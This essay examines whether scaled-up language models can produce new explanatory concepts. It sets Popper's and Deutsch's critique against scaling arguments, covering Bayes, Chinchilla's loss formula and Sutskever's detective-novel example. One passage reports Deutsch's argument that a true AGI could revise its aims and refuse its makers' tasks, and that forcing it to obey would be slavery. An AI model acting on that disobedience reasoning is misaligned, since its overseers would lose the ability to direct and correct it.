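# Can scaled-up generative models make conceptual leaps beyond their training data? The explanatory-knowledge critique and the evidence

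## What would count as a conceptual leap, and what are generative models trained to do?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples, such as texts or pictures, to produce more material of the same kind. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, called large language models. These models first learn to imitate what people have written, so philosophers, scientists and engineers disagree about whether they can arrive at ideas that nobody has written. The disagreement is sharpest over conceptual leaps, which are ideas that change the hypotheses people can state or take seriously, such as natural selection or gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that such ideas come from guesswork and criticism, and that no system can extract them from data. Others expect that larger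 models with more training will make such leaps.

In mid-2025, the record favored the doubters. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had announced in April that top scientists credited the company's newest models with good and useful novel ideas. But in June, the RAND commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) found no language model that had turned its training data into a new conceptual discovery. It described such a discovery as an idea that, once put into words, makes a listener say "I get it now" and start building on it. Its model example was the ring structure of benzene, which the chemist August Kekulé arrived at after a daydream of a snake eating its own tail. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, did not qualify because its breakthrough, though huge, was on a computational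 problem that scientists already understood well.

A few months earlier, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had argued from his own experience in *The Einstein AI model*. He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but when he started a PhD he found he was a mediocre researcher because he could not invent anything that was not in a book. He thought language models were students of that sort. They fill in gaps between things people already know, and the hardest tests for them consist of questions with known answers. Copernicus, by contrast, put the Sun at the centre against everything in his "training dataset". Wolf wrote that this kind of science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed", and that current methods were on course to deliver "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

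Neither text argues that a language model could *never* make a conceptual leap. The RAND author reported an absence of such leaps. Wolf blamed incentives, and he left open that different training might supply better ones. His evidence was his own career and some history of science, and he did not test a model. The claim that goes back to Popper and Deutsch is much stronger. Both texts predate November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed all four of his machine checks.

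### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The example model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08.

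Training compares these probabilities with the word that the writer actually used. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

The loss is about 0.82 (in natural logarithms) if the next word is *all* and about 2.53 if it is *that*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process with more text. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

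The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the examples come. The formula has no term for truth or explanation. This supports the doubters only to a limited extent, because the loss determines what training rewards but not what the network has to learn to achieve a low loss. For example, learning some arithmetic helps a model correctly complete "The square root of 4 is" and a thousand sentences like it.

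To write text, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. The network first produces a raw score *u* for each token, and the program converts the scores into probabilities like this, where τ is the temperature:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the probability of the word *all* stays at 0.44. At τ = 0.1, Jurafsky and Martin calculate that it rises to 0.95, which makes the output nearly deterministic. At τ = 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

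In the formula, temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so a high setting makes unlikely words more frequent without making the model any better at telling a brilliant unlikely word from a silly one. The exponential function is also never zero, so every possible text has some probability of appearing. A model trained only on text written up to 1900 could in principle produce the general theory of relativity, but so could random typing. The question is whether the model would produce such a text with more than a negligible probability, and whether anything in the system would then pick it out from the nonsense.

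Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training, and next-token prediction is only the first. In the second, the model learns from examples to follow instructions, and in the third it learns which of two answers people prefer. The fourth is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model attempts a problem that has a clear right answer, such as one in mathematics, and a fixed rule checks the attempt. In a common version, which *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) outlines, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable, and the others less so. Temperature determines how much the attempts differ.

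Rather than training the model to imitate its data, this fourth stage trains it to produce correct answers, whether or not anyone has ever written down how to reach them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the method's popularity partly to its ability to work where no data exist. But the model generates the attempts itself, so if every attempt in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. Someone also has to supply the rule for checking answers, which is easy for a sum and much harder for a new theory of gravity.

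Most image generators work by diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to pictures, and a network learns to predict the noise so that the program can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a written description.

### Induction, deduction and abduction

Much of the argument about language models uses an old division of inferences into three kinds. A wet lawn can illustrate all three, and The Information Philosopher, an online reference work, uses wet grass as its example of the third.

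A man who knows that rain always wets the grass hears rain during the night and concludes that the lawn is wet. This is deduction, because if his premises are true, his conclusion must be true. His neighbour's diary records a wet lawn on 96 of the last 100 mornings after rain, so she concludes that the lawn will be wet after the next rain. This is induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes as inference from statistical data alone. A guest who slept through the night sees the wet lawn and concludes that it rained. This is abduction, because he adopts a hypothesis on the grounds that it would explain what he sees. He may be wrong, since someone may have left a sprinkler on.

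The word "abduction" has two meanings, and the difference is important for AI. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term, was concerned with how people come up with hypotheses. Most philosophers today use it for choosing the best explanation among those already proposed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, choosing works only if the right explanation is among them; otherwise the result is what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot".

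Suppose a guest finds the lawn wet, but the path beside it is dry and the sprinkler is broken. If he knows about dew, he can explain the wet grass. If he has never heard that air carries water, he must invent the idea, and weighing rain against sprinklers won't bring him any closer to it. In machine learning terms, dew is then outside his hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses a learner can represent.

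An abduction can be impressive without introducing a new concept. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently explained this by proposing an unseen eighth planet, and observers soon found Neptune. Their explanation relied on the concept of a planet, which astronomers already had.

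### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how new ideas come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in a new way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking whose rules already allow them. A chemist who identifies another molecule of a known type is exploring. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes previously unthinkable ideas possible. Boden's example is Kekulé's work on benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Kekulé allowed the string to close, and this opened up a new branch of chemistry.

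*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) applies the scheme to move 37, the famous surprise move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It classes the move as exploratory, and relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. Wolf judged the move in much the same way, as a straight-A answer to a question set within the rules of Go, and thought the Einstein-level achievement would have been to invent the game.

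The line between exploring and transforming is less firm than the examples suggest. Boden conceded that any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether a given change is fundamental or a tweak. She also reported an objection by the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins that transformation is just exploration one level up, a search through possible rules. Boden kept the distinction because exploration leaves the original rules alone. But if Wiggins is right, one could search for a leap. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) similarly treats all three kinds of creativity as search operations for language models, and defines the transformational kind as a change to the assumptions that determine which solutions are admissible.

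Boden thought *combination* was the hardest of the three for a machine, because a program can pair up ideas endlessly but needs an enormous store of knowledge to tell which pairs are valuable. Programs that alter their own rules already existed, but she wrote in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that the difficulty was stating human values clearly enough for a program to judge the results. Language models have since acquired much of the knowledge she found missing, so we would expect them to be good at combination. Her worry about judging transformed ideas is harder to dismiss, because people also often misjudge such ideas when they first meet them.

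### Four meanings of "beyond the training data"

When people argue over whether a model can go beyond its training data, they may have any of four things in mind.

The weakest way to go beyond the training data is to produce a new string of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens, and a training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them. Nearly all the others are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the strings people have written down. Nobody seriously disputes that models routinely produce new sentences.

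A new true fact is more interesting. It can be as minor as the product of two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, or as important as the existence of Neptune. It also matters to whom the fact is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil and other senior people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* recounts that mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, and the posts were taken down. Boden separated ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the person who has them. She thought psychologists should study the second kind, and the same goes for machines. If a model arrived at relativity unaided, without having been exposed to it in any form, it would have made the leap even though physicists made it a century earlier. In a postscript to his essay,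 Wolf proposed a similar test, in which a model is given the setting of a discovery it has had no access to, to see whether it starts to generate the right questions.

New methods are another candidate. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for editing genes. Wolf counts this among his paradigm shifts, alongside special relativity, which seems to overrate it. The work won a Nobel Prize and changed biology, but it put a known mechanism to a new use, so on Boden's scheme it looks more like combination than transformation.

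A new explanatory concept is the most demanding of the four. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates it with electricity and magnetism, which physicists in the mid-nineteenth century described with separate laws. James Clerk Maxwell replaced these with a unified theory. His equations implied that electromagnetic waves travel through space, including kinds that nobody had detected, and this led to radio. The essay contends that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the day might have predicted them all perfectly and still never have found radio. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment. But it does illustrate the demand for an idea that accounts for the known measurements and also gives a reason to look for something that none of them had recorded.

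The dispute is about explanatory concepts. Deutsch holds that an explanation accounts for what we see in terms of what we do not see, and his followers can accept that models produce new sentences, facts and even methods. Wolf conceded more in early 2025, when he was already "quite convinced" that a model would soon write a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said this would not change his mind. A model's proof of a famous theorem therefore counts against the doubters only if it needed a concept that mathematicians did not have. That can be hard to establish, because methods and concepts tend to develop together. Calculus, for example, began as a set of techniques for finding tangents and areas, and the idea of a rate of change at a single instant came with it.

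## Why do Popper and Deutsch hold that explanations cannot be extracted from data?

Wolf and the RAND author judged language models by their performance so far, and later models may perform differently. Popper and Deutsch instead argue from logic, starting with a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

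People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen. Hume asked what justifies this expectation. Logic alone does not, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the sun won't rise. Past sunrises support the prediction only if the future will resemble the past. The only evidence for that is that it has done so until now, and relying on this evidence already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that we make such inferences out of habit and that no argument justifies them.

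Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no logical justification, but thought science could do without it. He argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that observations can refute a general theory but never establish it. For example, no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan refutes the claim. A scientist may guess a theory on any grounds, deduce its predictions, and then try hard to refute it. A theory that survives these attempts is better tested but still a guess.

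Popper held that our guesses don't come from repeated observations, which can't suggest a theory any more than they can prove one. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he recalled telling physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Nobody can just observe, because there is too much to look at and only a question makes some of it relevant. Similarly, no two sunrises are exactly alike, so a person who counts them as repetitions of the same event already has some idea of which differences don't matter.

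Popper's essay "The Bucket and the Searchlight" names the two pictures of the mind. In the bucket theory, experience pours in through the senses and knowledge accumulates. In the searchlight theory, which Popper held, a creature starts with expectations, some of them inborn, and uses them to decide where to look. It learns when something it sees conflicts with what it expected. Popper put the point most bluntly when he wrote that "there is no such thing as instruction from without", in a passage Deutsch quotes in his essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form.

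Popper's followers understandably distrust language models. Builders feed the models trillions of words and hope that knowledge will come out, which closely resembles the "bucket theory of the mind" that Popper rejected.

### What Deutsch adds

Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, thinks the usual criticism of induction, that it lacks a justification, is too mild. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) argues that even a justified induction would only predict what we are going to see, whereas science is mostly about things that nobody sees. Astronomers look at cold dots in the night sky and conclude that they are white-hot spheres powered by nuclear reactions. For millennia, most careful observers of the same dots believed they were lights fixed to a hollow sphere that turned around the Earth, and every clear night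 seemed to confirm it. More nights of watching would not have helped them, because somebody first had to think of the white-hot spheres.

Deutsch defines an explanation as a "statement about what is there, what it does, and how and why". This differs from a prediction. For example, a spectator who has seen a conjuring trick enough times can correctly predict every time that the woman in the box will come out in one piece, without having any idea how the trick works.

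Deutsch also denies that good predictions come from assuming that the future will be like the past. Before 2000, he had seen thousands of calendars, all showing years that began with 19. Yet at midnight on 31 December 1999 he expected a 20, and he expected that nobody would see a 19 in that position again for 17,000 years. He had never observed such a change, but he knew which regularity would break because he knew how calendars work. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader replied that a learner with more data, including data on how numbers carry, would also have predicted the 20. Whether this reply defends induction depends on what the learner does with the data.

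So theories begin as guesses. But people have always guessed, and for most of history their guesses led to no progress, so Deutsch needs to explain what makes some guesses worth having. Popper's answer was that they must be testable. Deutsch thinks testability isn't enough, and his main example is the seasons.

In the Greek myth, Hades abducts Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter negotiates her release, but a magic seed compels Persephone to return to him once a year, and while she is away Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is an explanation because it gives an unseen cause for winter, and it is testable. If Demeter's grief chills the Earth, winter must come everywhere at once, so a trip to Australia, where it is summer during the Greek winter, would have refuted the story.

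Such a refutation would have achieved little. The Greeks could have answered that Demeter drives the warmth away from her surroundings and that it ends up in the south. They could also have replaced the plot. In a variant that Deutsch made up, Persephone escapes, and each spring she takes revenge by blowing cold air into the underworld, which pushes the hot air up to us. This variant fits the same observations but gives a nearly opposite account of what is happening. Many other details could replace the marriage contract and the seed, so there is no reason to prefer the original myth to its rivals. Deutsch calls such explanations bad because they are easy to vary.

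Compare the true explanation. The Earth spins on an axis that is tilted relative to its orbit, by about 23.4 degrees, and the axis keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes around the Sun. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. When it leans away, the sunlight arrives at a lower angle and spreads over more ground. The height of the noon Sun, for a place north of the tropics, is simple to work out:

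midsummer: 90° − latitude + 23.4°

midwinter: 90° − latitude − 23.4°

In Athens, at latitude 38 degrees, this gives 75.4 degrees in midsummer and 28.6 degrees in midwinter. Ignoring the atmosphere, the sunlight that falls on flat ground is proportional to the sine of the angle, so Athens gets about twice as much at noon in June as in December. The same 23.4-degree tilt determines where the midnight sun begins (at latitude 66.6 degrees) and means that the southern hemisphere must have summer during the northern winter. Nobody can adjust the tilt to fit one of these facts without getting the others wrong. Deutsch says that if the seasons had turned out to be the same in both hemispheres, the theory's defenders "would have had nowhere to go". He calls an explanation hard to vary when every detail plays a role and none can be changed without ruining the explanation.

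Suppose an ancient Greek dislikes what the theory implies for distant countries. He could modify it to say that the tilt determines the seasons in the known world, but that everywhere else they come at the same time as in Greece. Both versions fit everything he has observed equally well. In machine learning terms, they agree on the whole training distribution and disagree only outside it, so he can't use the data to choose between them. The original is better because the modified theory no longer explains anything. If the tilt doesn't cause the seasons in Australia, it is hard to see how it could cause them in Greece.

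Deutsch uses the word "reach" for an explanation's ability to solve problems that it was not made for. According to him, people first proposed that the Earth's axis is tilted to explain why the Sun's height changes over the year, and the theory also explained the seasons, the midnight sun and the reversal of the seasons in the southern hemisphere. The theory covered the whole planet from the start, so it applied to Australia without extrapolation, whether or not the person who proposed it knew of Australia. We can learn the limits of an explanation's reach only from the explanation itself. For example, we expect gravity to work the same way on Mars as on Earth, but we don't expect Mars to have the same geography.

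The standard is persuasive in this example, but Deutsch gives no way to measure it. Two physicists who disagree about whether a new theory is hard to vary cannot settle the matter by calculation. This matters for machines because a program searching for good explanations would need some way to recognise them.

### Why Deutsch thinks a machine could do it

Deutsch nevertheless says in "Creative Blocks" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with the full range of human mental abilities, must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and the brain is a physical object. So some program can do whatever brains do when they create explanations.

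He draws a second conclusion from universality, about people. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argued that since brains can run any program, they differ from other computers only in speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both. He concluded that humans can in principle grasp any explanation that an alien or a machine could. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his summary that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". This goes further than the first conclusion, because a brain's ability to run any program doesn't show that the program people actually run can arrive at any explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose view Deutsch mentions in the interview, suspects that some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes.

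The critique of language models doesn't need that stronger claim. It needs only the idea that what matters is the kind of program. In "Creative Blocks" Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards AGI in sixty years, and he blamed philosophy. Researchers did not understand how people create knowledge, so they did not know what to program. He thought the missing piece might be a single idea. Humans have the ability and apes, he says, do not, so the instructions for it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. (One LessWrong commenter replied that the human addition may work only on top of much that apes already have, in which case it need not be a recipe for intelligence by itself.)

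If Deutsch is right, more computing power will not help. He thinks we have the wrong program, and a bigger computer would only run it faster or with more memory.

### Choosing among guesses and making them

Many AI researchers think of learning in terms of Bayes's rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch objects that the rule can only adjust or choose among guesses that somebody has already made. In the wet lawn example from the previous section, suppose a guest considers only two causes, and gives rain a probability of 80% and the sprinkler 20%. He then notices that the path is dry. If he thinks a dry path has a 5% chance after rain and a 60% chance after the sprinkler, the two products are 0.04 and 0.12, so he should now put rain at 25% and the sprinkler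 at 75%. His arithmetic is correct, but the lawn is actually wet with dew, which he never considered. More evidence about the path won't add dew to his list. He can reserve some probability for "something else", and a run of surprises may raise it, but he can't work out from that number what the other cause is.

Deutsch also denies that what scientists value in a theory behaves like a probability, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong post *The Worldview of David Deutsch*. If the theory that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion has probability q, its negation has probability 1 − q. But "the Sun does not run on nuclear fusion" explains nothing, however probable it is. Similarly, quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain most of what we know about fundamental physics. Scientists who sought only probable beliefs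 would therefore favour theories that claim very little.

This second argument works well against treating science as a search for the most probable theory. It has less force against language models than it might seem to, because they assign probabilities to the next word, not to theories about the world. The first argument is the one that matters here, because it concerns where a hypothesis that is not already on the list would come from.

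### A search without a fixed goal

Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is, at least in the abstract, a search through possible ideas, but he says nobody can fix the goal of that search beforehand. A chess engine has a fixed goal, and Deutsch writes that every improvement in such engines since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to reach it. A human player can decide mid-game to aim for the most interesting position instead, or abandon chess and invent another game. Science needs this freedom because people change their idea of what needs explaining, and of what would count as an explanation, as they work.

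The full version of "Creative Blocks", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, makes a related point about specifications. Suppose you ask programmers for a program that finds new explanations of dark matter, and you specify what you want by giving them a list of acceptable answers. If the program prints one of them, it hasn't discovered anything, because you had to think of that answer to list it.

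This argument is right about lists but weaker against tests, since, as one commenter pointed out, a program could check a proposed explanation against existing measurements without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. On Deutsch's theory of explanation, however, countless bad explanations would also pass, just as the revised Persephone myth does. Somebody would still have to pick out the good ones, using the same standard for which there is no calculation.

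The open-ended goal is also why Deutsch links intelligence to disobedience. A program that could revise any of its aims could refuse the task its makers had set. He concludes that such a program would be a person, and that forcing it to obey would be slavery. Separately from this moral claim, Deutsch says that anyone who wants to build an AGI will have to drop the method of "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". The training described in the previous section uses this method, since it lowers a fixed loss or raises a fixed reward.

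### Whose knowledge is it?

Deutsch thinks we can't tell whether a program creates explanations just by looking at its output, even if that output includes a good new explanation. As *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarizes his reasoning, nobody can tell by observation alone how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created. He therefore rejects the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation.

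Existing knowledge can produce new behaviour in new surroundings. Deutsch illustrates this in his interview with Patel, who had asked about cats that work out how to open doors. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest runs between trees it has never seen, along a path no wolf has ever taken. The behaviour is new every time, but Deutsch sees no creativity in it, because the knowledge is in the wolf's genes, as a program that turns any arrangement of trees into suitable movements. Another wolf in the same spot would do the same.

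Researchers have gotten robots to walk using programs that imitate evolution by making random changes and keeping the ones that work. Deutsch suspects that the engineers put much of the necessary knowledge into the starting point without noticing, so he proposes starting from random numbers. He predicts that the robot will not learn to walk, and concedes that if it did, he would have been wrong about how hard the problem is.

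It is reasonable to suspect that a language model's impressive answer was already in its input, as the episode of GPT-5 and the old mathematics papers showed. But if critics assume this about every impressive answer, no answer could count against their critique, which Popperians in particular should object to. Deutsch's own robot experiment suggests addressing this by controlling the input, which for a language model means knowing what was in its training data.

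### The argument in steps

Deutsch has not set out his case against language models as a formal argument, but his texts supply the parts for one:

1. An explanation describes things beyond the data and how they bring the data about. The data therefore neither contain it nor logically imply it.
2. Generalising from repeated observations does not close this gap. At best it yields predictions, and it needs a prior theory to decide what counts as a repetition.
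3. So every new explanation has to start as a guess, and only criticism can turn guesses into knowledge.
4. To create explanations in this way, a program must be able to form hypotheses that nobody has listed for it, and to revise the standards by which it judges them.
5. A generative model is a program that generalises from examples and pursues objectives that its designers have fixed.
6. More parameters, data and computation leave it the same kind of program.
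7. Therefore no generative model creates new explanations, however large it grows. If a good explanation appears in its output, the knowledge came from the training data, the designers or the users.

The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are true and step 5 means that this is *all* a generative model does. The first step is very hard to dispute, and the case of the two theories of the seasons supports it well. Steps 5 and 6 are vulnerable because they are claims about particular machines, which Popper's logic can't establish. Deutsch wrote the essays behind the argument before ChatGPT existed. Moreover, fixing the loss function doesn't determine what the network learns. Whether training a neural network is induction in the sense of step 2 is a separate question.

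In Deutsch's account, people make new theories out of ideas they already have, which they join together, change and extend because they want better ones. He therefore can't use the common objection that language models merely recombine what they have read. Any difference between a scientist and a language model has to lie in criticism and the choice of problem.

### What Deutsch says about language models

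Deutsch discussed the limits of language models on a podcast in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out (Tanett (2023), in *AGI (with David Deutsch)*, lists the topic). He said more in a later interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, with the founder of the software company Sana and a co-president of Spotify. He uses language models himself and thinks he writes perhaps twice as fast with them. He expects them to speed up progress greatly, as printing, computers and the internet did. He says they are going in "a great direction", but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI.

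Gustav Söderström of Spotify suggests to Deutsch that if a model's output looks so much like ours, the simplest explanation is that it does what we do. Deutsch answers that it doesn't do what we do at all, although people also do plenty of things that create no knowledge. When he adds 357 to 753 in his head, for example, he follows a procedure towards a well-defined result. A gardener, by contrast, works out what the garden should be while she is working on it. Deutsch agrees that the brain, a chess engine and a language model are equivalent as hardware, but he says that their programs differ and that there is one kind of program "we don't understand even in principle".

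Deutsch says little in the interview about how language models work. The support for "almost the opposite" comes mostly from his older essays, where he argued that improving an AI means narrowing its range, while an AGI must be free to consider anything. That description fits chess engines better than language models, which write about practically any subject. Some of his older examples are also less convincing now. Before ChatGPT's release, he told Patel that telling a story is a typical creative activity, of the same kind as forming an explanation. In 2019 he wrote that people learn language by creative conjecture and criticism. Language models now tell stories and handle language fluently after training that began with predicting the next word. Deutsch can answer that they do so without understanding, or that the creativity was in the texts they learned from. But if fluent language is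 possible without conjecture, it is less clear than it was in 2019 which other achievements require it.

When the hosts ask what a sign of AGI would look like, Deutsch says it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, well enough for others to program it, rather than anything in the machine. By that standard, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count. Elsewhere he has been a little more accommodating, and agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a test that involves a theory of quantum gravity.

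Deutsch has long held that a forecast needs an explanation behind it. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, he said that people who predict that a statistical trend will continue, without a hard-to-vary account of its cause, might as well say that a wizard did it. He was not talking about AI, but the remark applies to anyone who expects general intelligence because models have improved steadily with size. They need to explain why size produces the improvement, and why the same cause should go on to produce new explanations.

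## Why do others expect scaling to be enough?

Deutsch asks for an explanation behind every forecast, and people who expect larger models to reach general intelligence do have one. It goes roughly like this:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as its builders add parameters, data and computation.
2. Some words in a text are predictable only to a reader who knows what is going on in it. To get the loss low enough, a network therefore has to represent whatever produced the text, such as facts, motives and physical causes.
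3. A network that represents these things understands them.
4. Anything that understands the world well enough can work out things that nobody has written down, and some of these will be new theories.

The first step is based on measurements. The second is an argument about an ideal predictor, and the last two depend on how closely real networks resemble that predictor.

### Loss falls predictably

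In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that the loss of language models fell along smooth curves as the models grew. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added when the network is too small to capture every pattern, and the third is the loss added when it has seen too little text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. These values are specific to the models and texts of 2022.

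DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. DeepMind then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and the smaller model did perform better. Returns diminish, since a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the second term by a factor of only 2.2.

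The formula predicts the loss, but not what a model with that loss can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a set of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%. At about 0.76, or 47%, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics that Pachocki's colleagues had long thought about. He concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a stronger claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" it.

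### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration of the second step in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone in a room to reveal the murderer, and the next word is the name. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name, but knowing the author's favourite phrases won't help.

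Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects. A model that can't tell who did it gives each suspect a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the name is ln 8, or about 2.08. A model that has solved the case has a loss near zero on the name. Solving the murder therefore lowers the average loss over the whole book by only about 0.00002. So a lot of what we would call understanding affects only the last decimal places of the loss, and a model will make the easier gains from grammar and style first. Pachocki similarly expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor E. But a model could also gain 0.00002 by predicting commas slightly better, so a low loss doesn't prove that the model understands the plot.

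The example also concerns the easier kind of abduction, choosing the best explanation from a list. The author introduces all the suspects and plants clues that point to one of them. The reader, like the guest who weighs rain against the sprinkler, doesn't have to come up with a new explanation, such as dew.

### Compression as understanding

Researchers often make the same argument in terms of compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in less space, by giving likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so in the textbook example from the first section, *all* (0.44) takes 1.2 bits and *that* (0.08) takes 3.6. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent, and thinks most AI methods merely use the intelligence that comes from training a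 compressor on a very large amount of data.

Compression might lead to understanding because an explanation can take less space to store than the data it explains. For example, someone who wants to store the height of the noon Sun at midsummer and midwinter in ten thousand towns can save space by keeping only the latitudes and a formula that uses the Earth's 23.4-degree tilt. But a compact description isn't necessarily a true explanation. Navigators still calculate with a hollow sphere of stars that turns around the Earth, because it compresses the positions of the stars at night very well, even though no such sphere exists. Describing the stars as white-hot balls of gas helps with compression only when the data include something else, such as the spectrum of starlight. The internet contains plenty of such data, but it also contains the explanation, because people have already found it.

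Some training data records results that nobody has explained. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky pointed out that training texts include the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists only had to run the experiment and write down what happened, but a model that predicts the results has to work out what nature would do. So the loss can reward knowledge that no human has, which is the best argument for the fourth step. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 40 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed. A model that contained general relativity could have predicted their tables better.

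However, it could have done just as well by adding a correction of the right size for Mercury. Deutsch would call this correction easy to vary, but it would give the same loss on those tables. A network might still favour the theory if the theory also covered many other observations. A later section describes experiments on predicting orbits that test what networks learn.

### The imitation ceiling

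John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the first stage of training teaches a model to imitate everything on the web, and that the resulting model can write what "looks like random web pages". Web pages contain mistakes, and the model learns to imitate those too. If 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney, a model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of 1.39, so training favours the first model even though the second is more accurate. More parameters and data would only make the model match the 30% more exactly.

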